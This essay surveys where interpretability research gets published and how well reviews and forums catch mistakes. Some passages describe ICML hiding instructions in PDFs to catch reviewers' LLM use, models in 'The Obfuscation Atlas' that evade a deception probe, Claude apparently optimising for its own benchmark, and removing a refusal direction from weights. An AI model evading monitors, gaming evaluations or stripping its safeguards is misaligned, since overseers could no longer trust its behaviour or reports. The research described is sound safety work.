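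These rates give a rough idea of how long publication takes. From January 2026 to January 2027, the deadlines are 98, 142 and 119 days apart, which averages four months. If every round accepts a paper with probability $p$ and takes time $t$, and the authors resubmit until they succeed, the expected wait is

$$E[T]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,t\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{t}{p}$$

With $p=1/4$ and $t=4$ months, the average wait is four rounds, or 16 months. A minority of very long waits raises this average. About 58% of papers would be accepted within three rounds, or a year, while 32% would still be unaccepted after 16 months.

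The weakest assumption here is that every paper has the same chance. If half of all papers have a 45% chance in each round and the other half have 5%, the overall acceptance rate is still 25%, but the stronger papers wait about nine months on average and the weaker ones wait almost seven years. In practice, researchers would abandon the weaker papers or submit them elsewhere long before that. In this example, papers rejected once have only about a 20% chance in the next round, because more of them are weak.

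Other factors can shorten or lengthen the wait. Authors use the reviews to improve their papers, which should raise the chance of acceptance, and even an unchanged paper may have better luck with reviewers on a second attempt. But a team that needs new experiments may miss the next deadline, adding another four months. Sixteen months is therefore a reasonable warning for someone whose job application depends on a publication, but it doesn't reliably predict how long any particular paper will take.

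### Obligations and limits for authors

Submitting a paper can also oblige an author to review other submissions. At ICML, at least one qualified author of each paper must serve as a reviewer. At ICLR, the reviewing author must review at least three papers, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six. Papers without a qualified author are exempt.

A paper can be rejected because a coauthor broke the rules when reviewing other papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 people reviewing on those papers' behalf had broken its rules on using language models. ICML had a stricter and a looser set of rules, and matched papers with reviewers according to which set each had agreed to. To catch violations, it hid instructions in the PDFs that would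 make a language model use certain phrases in a review, and people checked each flagged review by hand. An area chair with 16 papers had one rejected for this reason.

ICLR's new submission limits mostly affect newcomers. For the 2027 meeting, each author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer needs at least one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which includes the large machine learning, language and vision conferences and TMLR. Papers at non-archival workshops don't count. An independent researcher with two finished results but no qualifying paper has to choose one result or find a qualified coauthor. If authors exceed the limit, ICLR randomly selects which of the excess papers to reject.

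According to ICLR's blog post about these policies, about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. Those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with authors on the programme committee, though many were excellent. The chairs want to save reviewers' time without shutting newcomers out. They admit that established researchers could exploit the limit by selling or trading their names on papers they did not work on, and ask people to report such offers. Teams from mentoring programmes will rarely be affected by the limit, because their mentors usually qualify as reviewers.

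A new rule for the 2027 meeting also limits each author to 20 papers, though fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than that the year before. Submitting a weak draft to see what happens is risky, because ICLR will publish it with the authors' names even if they withdraw it after the deadline.

### What reviewers look for

ICML asks for original, rigorous research of significant interest to the machine learning community, with claims supported by reproducible experiments or sound theory. ICLR's chairs distinguish correctness, which is mostly objective but can take enormous work to check, from significance, which depends on a research community's taste. An interpretability paper can fail on significance even if every experiment works, because reviewers may see no reason to care how one model handles one kind of prompt.

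Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, advises in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) that a paper should make one to three specific claims, give strong evidence for them and explain why they matter. Readers will remember only a few sentences, so authors have to choose those sentences and move many of their other findings to an appendix.

Nanda considers a result novel if it should change how likely readers think something is. By that standard, careful replications of shaky results are novel, and so are failures to replicate popular ones. But he observes that many reviewers disagree, which rewards ambitious, poorly supported claims over simple, solid ones.

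His paper on refusal shows how to argue for novelty when the basic idea is familiar. Language models refuse many harmful requests, and the paper found that this refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions, so the paper instead emphasised that refusal was an especially interesting concept and that anyone could cheaply disable it by removing the direction from the model's weights. People could already disable refusal by retraining the model, but this method came from interpretability.

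**Earlier work.** Some research had already looked for a refusal direction, with less convincing results. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" therefore had to explain why its results were better, and pointed to larger effects, tests on more models and uses in practical tasks. Nanda built on someone else's study of a network that plays Othello. The earlier study had recovered the board state from the network's activations with non-linear probes, and Nanda showed that simpler linear probes were enough. He had to present that as an advance without taking credit for the original discovery.

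He recommends stating in the introduction exactly what is new. If time is short, he recommends using a language model to find related papers, though reading the literature is much better. In this field, the search should include forum posts and lab articles, because a reviewer who knows of an overlooked post may reasonably ask what the paper adds to it.

An interpretability method has to outperform some baseline. The conclusions of Kantamneni and colleagues' ICML study of sparse autoencoders became much more negative after they looked hard for better baselines. A reviewer might ask for the same comparisons, which are easier to run before the deadline than during a six-day reply period. If a method combines several changes, Nanda advises removing them one at a time to see which ones matter.

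The number of models a paper needs depends on its claim. A single convincing example is enough to show that something can happen, but a claim that it generally happens needs a range of models and contexts. An author who can study only one model can make the narrower claim, though it may interest reviewers less. Nanda's warning against exaggeration applies particularly to case studies, where it is easy to show only the clearest examples. He recommends including some random ones too.

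He also distrusts results with a p-value above 0.001 in exploratory work, where researchers could have tested a vast number of hypotheses. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance if there is no real effect.) He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology experiments, in which 74% of findings with p-values up to 0.005 held up, but only 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05 did. Those rates may not apply to neural networks, but experiments on them are usually much easier to repeat, so a reviewer can fairly ask why nobody repeated one.

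Theory can also help. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque, Heimersheim, Gleave and Cundy, received an honourable mention at ICML 2026 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, 2026). Taufeeque and colleagues trained language models on coding tasks that allowed cheating, and penalised the models when a linear probe detected deception in their activations. Some models deceived openly, while others evaded the probe by changing either their activations or their behaviour. The award committee liked that the paper combined experiments in a realistic setting with a proof that the usual training method does not directly push a model to manipulate its activations. It also praised the practical finding that a strong penalty helps if training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Its one complaint was that talk of a model's honesty can sound anthropomorphic.

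Few accepted papers do all that. But ICML's chairs shortlisted papers for the awards partly on whether they would interest people beyond a niche subcommunity, and ordinary reviewers from outside interpretability are likely to want some of that too. The introduction has to explain why the result matters to them. NeurIPS makes this a little easier by inviting in-depth analysis of the limitations of existing methods, and much interpretability work fits that description.

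Reviewers may also have become more suspicious. ICLR's chairs think current AI systems choose research questions poorly even when their results are correct, and refer readers to a post about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models. An author with a small but real finding therefore has another reason to explain early why the question was worth asking.

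### Is it worth the effort?

Nanda prefers to do whatever research seems most valuable and to "shoe-horn it into a peer review friendly lens at the end", if at all. He acknowledges that he has the freedom to do this and that other people's careers depend on publications. He advises beginners to choose a project whose story will be fairly obvious, such as a method that beats the best existing one on a clear measure. This is sensible for a first paper, but it means thinking about the eventual readers from the beginning.

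Researchers have disagreed about how much work peer review adds. Some who wanted AI safety organisations to publish more estimated that turning a rough preprint or blog post into a peer-reviewed paper takes 10–20% of a project's time, or about two and a half to five weeks of a six-month project. In their experience, this work often made the writing much clearer and the results more rigorous. They estimated that useless tasks, such as changing the page layout or running an experiment with a predictable outcome to satisfy a reviewer, took no more than 5% of the project's time, or a little over a week.

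Nanda thought that a serious attempt at a conference paper usually took more effort than that. He agreed that good writing was worth the time and admired the effort Anthropic put into its articles, but thought Anthropic was probably right not to submit them to conferences. His main concern was that researchers have to shape their results into a story that reviewers like, and reviewers' preferences are not closely related to what makes interpretability research good. This does a lot of harm if it influences which projects people choose. For the modular addition work, he and his coauthors decided to write a conference paper only after doing the research. That limited the harm, but they still had to change the presentation considerably, and he wasn't sure that getting the paper into ICLR had been worth it.

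Both sides relied on experience, and were partly talking about different downsides. The 10–20% estimate covers the work after a team has a result. Much of that work would improve a forum post too, and AI tools have since reduced the reformatting to almost no effort. The estimate leaves out the valuable projects that nobody starts because they would be hard to publish, and there is no obvious way to measure those. It also seems to apply only to papers accepted fairly soon, since a team that revises for three conferences in a row will spend considerably longer.

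Choosing the venue last avoids most of the hidden downside. A team can finish the research, publish a clear write-up, and then ask whether a conference paper would take a few more weeks or require a different project. If it would require a different project, a journal or workshop may suit the result better.

### Transactions on Machine Learning Research

TMLR is the most obvious alternative for sound work that conference reviewers might find unexciting. It has long asked its reviewers mainly whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of its readers would be interested. A paper doesn't have to be important to the whole field. A careful replication or a limited finding about one model has a better chance under those criteria than under ICML's.

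Authors can submit to TMLR at any time, so a team whose paper was just rejected can spend two months on new experiments without missing a deadline. Some TMLR papers are also presented at conferences, including 64 at NeurIPS 2026. One of these, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou, Niu, Dutta and Gurevych, is about circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. A TMLR paper also qualifies its authors as ICLR reviewers, which exempts them from the limit on newcomers.

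TMLR now limits submissions as well. A commenter on *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reported that the journal's single-author papers had increased 13-fold in one year, and another commenter quoted its new rules, which give every researcher an annual submission budget. Each submission uses part of every author's budget, and it uses less of each author's budget when the paper has more authors.

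Let $N_k$ be the number of papers that someone could submit in a year if all of them had $k$ authors. A paper with $k$ authors then costs each of them $1/N_k$ of a year's budget. Someone with $m$ papers, the $j$th of which has $k_j$ authors, has to stay within

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N_{k_j}}\le 1,\qquad N_1=2,\quad N_9=9$$

A single-author paper costs half the budget and a nine-author paper costs a ninth. Someone who submits one paper alone and four with eight coauthors has used

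$$\frac{1}{2}+4\cdot\frac{1}{9}=\frac{17}{18}$$

and has no room for another of either kind that year. Active reviewers and editors for the journal get twice the budget, so the same person could submit two papers alone and eight with eight coauthors.

TMLR's submission limit won't affect most independent researchers, since few finish more than two good papers alone in a year. It matters more to mentors, as does arXiv's monthly cap. A team can get around arXiv's cap by choosing a different submitter, but TMLR requires every author to have enough submission budget, so one coauthor who has run out can block the paper. Mentors can increase their budget by reviewing for the journal.

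### The Alignment Journal

In 2026, the Alignment Journal began inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It publishes research on how to understand, predict and steer AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's. The initial senior editors include Daniel Murfet, who studies how structure develops inside networks during training, and Andrew Saxe, who works on the theory of deep learning. Interpretability researchers can therefore expect editors who understand the subject, but the journal's scope excludes most interpretability work, so it is worth checking before submitting.

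Alignment Journal lists three criteria. A paper has to be correct and state its caveats as prominently as their seriousness requires. It has to advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, which a good synthesis of known ideas can do. It should also be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now, which is much more demanding than TMLR's requirement that someone be interested in the paper.

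The journal also wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It will reject an interpretability paper without review if the paper reports findings about a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". It may also reject agendas and surveys without review if they lack a strong contribution or a deep synthesis.

For example, a paper that found induction heads in a new model and measured the effect of disabling them would not qualify, however good its experiments were. A paper would have a better chance if it proved when disabling a component can show that a model relies on it, and used induction heads to test the theory. Similarly, DeepMind's finding that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders on one task would probably not be enough by itself. A theorem about when such autoencoders must lose the information a probe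 needs would fit well, and DeepMind's experiments could be evidence that those conditions occur in practice.

This rule will frustrate people who think careful observation is the most useful thing interpretability can offer at present. Biologists collected many observations before they had much theory, and a journal that required a formal claim would have excluded most of them. But observations about particular models can already be published in several places, and the models soon go out of date. A small journal can reasonably focus on longer-lasting work that conference reviewers may not be equipped to judge.

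The journal welcomes negative results, including impossibility theorems, refutations of published work, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Rigorous experiments on misaligned behaviour in leading AI systems are also in scope.

The journal has some unusual procedures. It lists papers under review on its homepage, and researchers can volunteer to review one that interests them. Volunteers may know a narrow subject better than any reviewer an editor would have thought of, but they may also be friends or rivals of the authors, so editors still have to choose carefully. The journal also shares reviewers' comments with readers in a reviewer abstract, which should warn them if the authors have not shared the code or data needed to repeat the work.

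The Alignment Journal is archival and will consider substantial expansions of workshop or conference papers. A philanthropic fund provided its first year of funding, and it has no track record yet for universities to judge. Distill's editors came to doubt that being a journal did much to help unconventional work, and the Alignment Journal may face the same problem. For now, the main reason to submit is the quality of reviewing its editors hope to offer.

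### ICLR's blog post track

ICLR also reviews blog posts, a format that suits some of the work otherwise published on forums or at workshops. Its 2026 call asked for new perspectives on existing methods, reviews that show the shortcomings of earlier work, discussions of problems such as reproducibility, and ideas tried without success. Submissions closed on 7 December 2025, and decisions came eleven weeks later, on 21 February. Accepted authors could present a poster in the main conference's poster session.

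Posts in this track must not advertise earlier publications by their authors or their authors' lab. Authors must also declare any current or recent collaboration with the people whose papers they discuss, and reviewers then judge whether the post is critical enough. DeepMind's team could hardly have used the track to promote one of its own methods, but an outsider who had tried that method on several open models and found that it often failed would have had a good case for a post.

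The organisers prefer clear ideas to elaborate design and want to avoid the hundred or more hours of work they associate with Distill. A post can be an ordinary Markdown file with a few plots. This makes the track one of the lowest-effort ways to publish a peer-reviewed critique or failed experiment, if the author can wait for its annual deadline.

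## How well each channel catches mistakes

Reviewers may notice a mistake before publication, readers may point it out in public afterwards, or another team may find it by running the experiment again. Conferences organise review, and forums make public comment easy. No channel guarantees replication, though it takes much less work when the models are open and the code is public.

### What each check can find

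A missing baseline is the easiest mistake to spot, because a careful reader can find it from the paper alone. Reviewers often ask for extra comparisons, and commenters can do the same. An exact replication is less useful for catching this mistake, since it omits the same comparison and gets the same flattering result.

Readers can also notice when a method has been tuned too closely to its own benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how a researcher left Claude to improve a sparse autoencoder on an artificial benchmark. Within about two days, the autoencoder's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.88 to 0.97. A commenter objected that Claude seemed to be optimising directly for the evaluation, so some of the gains could be noise. The researcher had already suspected this and agreed that there was probably a lot of it.

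Coding bugs are much harder to find from a PDF. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the NeurIPS 2021 review form, on which a reviewer could choose "fairly confident" while stating that "Math/other details were not carefully checked". People usually find bugs when they run the code or try to reproduce a result and get a different number.

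Commenters on LessWrong helped correct a weekend experiment in *stefanhex's shortform*. The experiment compared sparse autoencoders with K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance in the activations, which autoencoders matched only with more than 100 active features. A reader who tried to reproduce this got 60%, then 72% with stefanhex's formula, and so suspected the formula. The main problem was that stefanhex had defined explained variance differently from the source of the autoencoder scores. After the correction, clustering explained 72–87%, about as much as basic autoencoders and less than better ones. stefanhex credited two commenters, kept the old text in a reply, and concluded that the result was not evidence for or against autoencoders.

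Mistakes in theory can also survive until someone builds on the work. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects an earlier post about how a network could run many small computations on shared neurons. The post's error calculations were wrong for networks with several layers, where the errors would have grown too large. One of the researchers then coded a small example by hand to check the new mathematics, and found that it still left some details vague.

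The hardest mistake to catch is a false explanation that fits the evidence. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a researcher who nearly made one. The researcher had found an autoencoder feature that responds to repeated text and wanted to know which attention head produced it. Setting one head's output to zero reduced the feature's activity by 57%, and the researcher began writing this up as a neat circuit. But replacing the output with its average value, another standard way to disable a head, raised the activity by 7%. The head's output was never exactly zero in training, so the first result may have been an artifact of setting it to zero. Reviewers who know that these methods can disagree may ask for both, but they can't predict the second result from the first.

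### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They sent 170 randomly chosen submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

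Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the committees. This time there were 203 disagreements, or 23.0%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but there was no sign that decisions had become less consistent. The committees accepted an average of 22.7% of the papers. If they had picked that share at random, they would have disagreed on

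$$2\times0.227\times(1-0.227)\approx35.1\%$$

So the committees did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. Most of their agreement was about papers to reject. In about half of the disagreements, a given committee accepted the paper and the other rejected it. The share of one committee's accepted papers that the other would have rejected is therefore about

$$\frac{0.230/2}{0.227}\approx51\%$$

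A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that NeurIPS accepted, but accepted only 14.9% of those it rejected. A NeurIPS rejection is thus weak evidence against a good paper, and an acceptance doesn't show that a paper is better than one that narrowly missed.

The committees often disagreed for reasons other than errors, so their disagreements don't show that half of accepted papers are wrong. When the organisers asked area chairs about the disagreements, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper that could have been accepted or rejected. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how much a contribution mattered. But sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS rejected four papers for flaws it considered fatal, even though one committee had accepted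 them.

The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement because some authors put more effort into answering the more favorable reviews. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher score.

Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions needn't be correct. Two committees can agree on a paper because both overlooked the same bug. Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that about half of the variation in calibrated scores came from individual reviewers' opinions. Scores correlated significantly with later citations among papers rejected in 2014, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had recognised poor papers well but had struggled to identify good ones. Citations measure influence, however, and a paper with a false explanation can be very influential. Neither experiment used papers with known errors, so neither could measure what share of errors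 reviewers catch.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewing has changed a lot since 2021. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites Pangram's estimate that about 21% of official ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared how well human and AI-written reviews predicted that conference's decisions. Among 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI-written reviews. Among 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the figures were 80% and 75%. This favours human reviewers, but the area chairs who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more. The decisions themselves may also have been wrong, so matching them doesn't show that a review was right.

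An official trial at AAAI-26, another large AI conference, had more encouraging results. The organisers used an AI system that could run code and search the web. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that their survey of authors, reviewers and chairs received 5,834 responses. On balance, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other things. However, the system misread some equations and tables, and had trouble distinguishing serious problems from minor ones.

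*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI reviews of papers from ICLR 2026 and the journal *Nature Communications*. The AI reviews widened the range of criticism, but their recommendations were too positive, many of their criticisms were generic, and the evidence for the criticisms was uneven. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's chairs also found AI-written reviews more generous.

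These results are compatible, because a purpose-built system with coding tools may well review papers better than a chatbot prompted by a hurried reviewer. Such a system could be particularly useful for interpretability papers with public code, where it might catch a wrong formula like stefanhex's. But people's satisfaction with its reviews is weaker evidence of their quality than a count of the real errors they found.

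### A conference paper on group operations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of a mathematical group. Given elements $a$ and $b$, the network has to name their combination, $ab$. For example, the elements could be the ways to reorder five cards, where combining two means doing one after the other, which always gives a reordering in the same group.

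The researchers proposed that the network represents each element $g$ as a matrix $\rho(g)$, and that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group operation. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix and the score is highest. Chughtai and colleagues studied the networks' weights and outputs, disabled parts of the networks, and concluded that networks consistently learn this algorithm. ICML accepted the paper.

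In December 2023, ten months after the preprint, a second team gave a different explanation of similar networks, in which the networks divide the group into cosets, equal-sized blocks built from a smaller group inside it. Its paper also passed peer review. In October 2024, a third team combined parts of both explanations into a more complete one. Lan and colleagues described this dispute.

The correction took about 20 months and came from other researchers who examined networks of the same kind. ICML's reviewers could check that the evidence fitted the proposed algorithm, but somebody had to work out another algorithm before anyone could tell whether it fitted better. Mistakes were unusually easy to catch in this case because the networks were tiny and anyone could train more of them. A false explanation of a large language model could easily go uncorrected for longer.

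### A lab note on crosscoders

Anthropic's October 2024 update introduced crosscoders, a version of the sparse autoencoder that can learn from two models at once. Researchers can use them to compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Each feature has one activation, $f_i(x)$, but a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector has almost no length in the base model, chat training appears to have added that feature.

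The problem was in the training penalty, which in this case is

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

Training penalizes the length of a feature's vector in both models. It can therefore shrink the base model's vector to zero, even though the base model uses the concept, if this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Training can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, so that each feature looks specific to its model.

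*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found both effects about six months later. It even found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction. Most of the chat-only features from the original method weren't specific to the chat model. The researchers then trained a crosscoder without that penalty, keeping only the strongest activations in each batch. This version produced fewer apparent chat-only features, but most of them were genuine.

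A sharp reviewer might have suspected the first effect from the formula alone, but measuring it required new training runs and a way to test whether a missing base vector would have been useful. The second team showed that the method produces false differences, but because it studied its own crosscoders, it did not measure how many of the features in Anthropic's experiment were false.

### A forum post on introspection

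In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models could sometimes detect an "injected thought", a pattern that researchers had added to their activations. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, tried a simplified version on small open models. These models also began to answer yes when asked if they detected an injected thought. But stronger injections also made them more likely to say yes when asked whether 1+1=3. Godet concluded that the effect in small models was purely noise, which pushed every confident "no" towards "yes".

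Another LessWrong user then published more positive results on a model with 32 billion parameters. Godet objected in the comments that noise could explain those too, and suggested asking about something other than the thought's presence or content, such as its location. The user replied that the injection had stopped before the model answered, and that answers to the control questions had barely changed in a wider set of tests. Godet was persuaded that something like introspection was going on and ran the location experiment.

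The result was *Introspection via localization* (2025), posted on 28 December, at most two months after the first post. Godet injected a pattern into one of five sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. Random guessing would score 20%, but one Gemma model reached 98% when Godet chose the best layer. Godet wrote that this "has updated me quite a bit". According to the follow-up, "There is no way to fake high accuracy on this task".

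Commenters found one anyway. When asked which sentence was most abstract, a Qwen model picked the one with the injection 90% of the time, about as often as when asked the original question. Someone else put typos in one sentence instead of an injection, and Qwen named that sentence as the location of the injected thought every time. When one sentence had an injection and another had typos, it chose the one with typos 94% of the time. The model may just be naming whichever sentence stands out. In reply to earlier objections, Godet had said that noticing an injection as something unusual could count as introspection, and that asking which sentence the model preferred had given chance results.

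The dispute is still open. *Introspection or entropy?*, a later forum post, reports evidence against introspection in current open models, while *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a failed replication under a strict test, in which a model had to detect the injection and identify its content. The comments quickly changed Godet's mind, but possibly in the wrong direction. Anyone who finds the first post today still sees its original conclusion and has to read the replies to learn that other people got different results.

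### Why these cases can't rank the channels

The corrections took about 20 months for the conference paper, six for the lab note and at most two for the forum post. These three cases don't show that forums correct mistakes fastest, because they leave out the mistakes in each channel that nobody has found. The three claims also weren't equally hard to correct. Testing a yes-or-no question on a small model takes much less work than finding a new algorithm inside a network.

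The channels also overlap. The group operations paper was public as a preprint before ICML accepted it, so readers could have corrected it at either stage. Researchers corrected Anthropic's note in a paper, and Godet's post criticized a lab's article. In all three cases, the decisive step was a new experiment or analysis. The discussion on LessWrong helped by suggesting which experiment to run.

Public replies also make corrections easier to see. If a reviewer finds a bug and the authors fix it before publication, outsiders may never know. Let $e$ be the share of a channel's claims that contain a serious error, $d$ the share of those errors that someone catches, and $v$ the share of catches that outsiders can see. The share of claims with a visible correction is then

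$$e\times d\times v$$

In an invented example, 30% of forum claims are wrong, people catch 30% of the errors, and 90% of the catches are public, so about 8% of forum claims have a visible correction. At a conference, 15% of submissions are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and 30% of the catches are public, so just under 3% of submissions have one. The forum's rate of visible corrections is three times as high, although the conference catches twice the share of errors.

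A fair comparison would start with a random sample of claims from each channel, similar in type and date, and all about open models with available code. People who didn't know where a claim had appeared would rerun its main experiment and apply tests agreed in advance, such as comparing the result with a strong baseline and disabling components in a second way. They would record which claims failed, whether anyone had already noticed, how long that took, and whether a reader of the original would find the correction. For conferences, they would also need the submitted drafts and confidential reviews to count the errors that authors fixed before publication.

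This would be expensive, because the study would need about 290 claims per channel to have an 80% chance of telling a 20% error rate from a 30% one at the usual 5% significance level. Asking volunteers to review papers with planted bugs would be cheaper, but people who expect a bug will look harder than ordinary reviewers. The new reproducibility tracks at NeurIPS and BlackboxNLP should produce some useful data, though authors choose which claims to test and will probably prefer famous or doubtful ones.

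## Who reads what: safety researchers, machine learning and NLP academics

Interpretability researchers don't all read the same things, so a correction published in one place may not reach everyone it would help. For several years, safety researchers and academics in machine learning and NLP studied the insides of language models with similar methods, but many people in each group knew little of what the other had published.

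### How the field split

NLP researchers were analysing linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. Their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and in 2020 ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, added an interpretability track to its main programme.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains that the newer community started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits in image networks from work on saliency maps. These maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision, were then what interpretability mostly meant in vision. Few people in machine learning were paying attention to NLP. At ICML that year, over three times as many papers referred to the main vision conference as to any of the ACL conferences. In 2021 the circuits researchers switched to language models,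 but they didn't engage with the NLP researchers who were already pursuing similar goals.

Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They often came because they thought AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it would help. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. They rarely posted it on arXiv or submitted it to academic venues. They may have assumed that NLP researchers weren't on the forums because they weren't interested, but many NLP researchers didn't know the discussions existed.

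When mechanistic papers began to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the authors hadn't read earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of research on its topic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community, and a few social media posts can't show how common the problem was. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the other side's reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. This seems right for induction heads. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads before, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olsson and colleagues with explaining how pairs of heads work together.

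### The case of activation patching

Activation patching is an example of misplaced credit. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability traced the technique to that year's paper on ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model. But two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME as non-mechanistic, although ROME uses activation patching. Nanda had avoided a strict technical definition of the field and wrote that it differed in its "culture" and "research taste". By that standard, whether a paper counted as mechanistic depended partly on who had written it.

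A newcomer who followed the guide's references would have missed the earlier papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the same gap in other popular introductions, whose reading lists on language models often started with papers from 2021 or 2022.

Researchers who miss older work can also repeat its mistakes. By 2018, NLP researchers had noticed that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe think sparse autoencoders face many of the same criticisms.

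### Signs of convergence

The two groups now write papers together. Sharkey and colleagues' survey of open problems, published in TMLR in September 2025, has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, safety nonprofits and several universities. A longer survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. Its contributors include Saphra and researchers known for NLP interpretability, such as Mor Geva and Hassan Sajjad. They write that scattered research communities have increasingly come together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

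Their survey also traces sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding, and compares the search for circuits in language models with attempts in the same decade to describe recurrent networks as simple state machines.

Barez and colleagues also cite informal work. They mark peer-reviewed papers and books in orange, and preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts in green. They advise readers to be cautious with green sources but not to assume they are worse, since some come from leading organisations that may have reviewed them carefully. An academic who would never browse LessWrong can find a post through these citations and see that it wasn't formally reviewed.

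Joint surveys are weak evidence about what other researchers read, because their co-authors already read each other's work. In slides for a talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. BlackboxNLP had even held a panel on the subject in 2023. There seem to be no newer attendance figures to show whether this has changed.

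### Measures of readership and citation

LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025. For comparison, AI 2027, a single forecast with its own website, had about 5 million users and 10 million page views. In an older count, around 40,000 logged-out users and 4,000 logged-in ones visited LessWrong in a typical week. Logged-out readers can't vote, so a post's karma reflects the views of a small part of its audience.

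Most of LessWrong's traffic goes to posts more than a year old. This helps an author whose result holds up, but it also means people keep reading posts whose conclusions later work has overturned.

These figures cover the whole site, including posts unrelated to AI, so they don't measure how many people read interpretability posts or how many of those readers are safety researchers or academics. There seems to be no published survey of how safety researchers find new work, so claims that "everyone" in the field reads the forum, or that nobody outside the field does, are based on personal experience.

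Academic readership is better documented, at least for papers. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, built a citation network of 185,384 papers, starting from everything published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023. A few famous papers can distort an average, so they used a measure that compares random pairs. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the citation counts of random papers from topics $A$ and $B$ in the same year, the score is

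$$\text{CSI}(A,B)=P(c_A>c_B)$$

For interpretability and machine translation papers from 2023, the score was 57.1%, so the interpretability paper was only somewhat more likely to have more citations. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, but this was also true of other tracks, so interpretability was not unusually good at reaching outsiders.

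Mosbach and colleagues used software to guess the topics of papers from other venues. The software separated interpretability from other topics with 78% and 88% accuracy on two test sets, so the exact shares are uncertain.

They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of those outsiders, 60% said that interpretability research gave them ideas, and the typical one used its concepts "sometimes". Most respondents thought progress in NLP would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. People interested in interpretability were probably more likely to respond. The researchers also examined individual papers and found many new methods that grew out of interpretability findings, but the most influential papers on other topics tended to cite such findings without depending on them.

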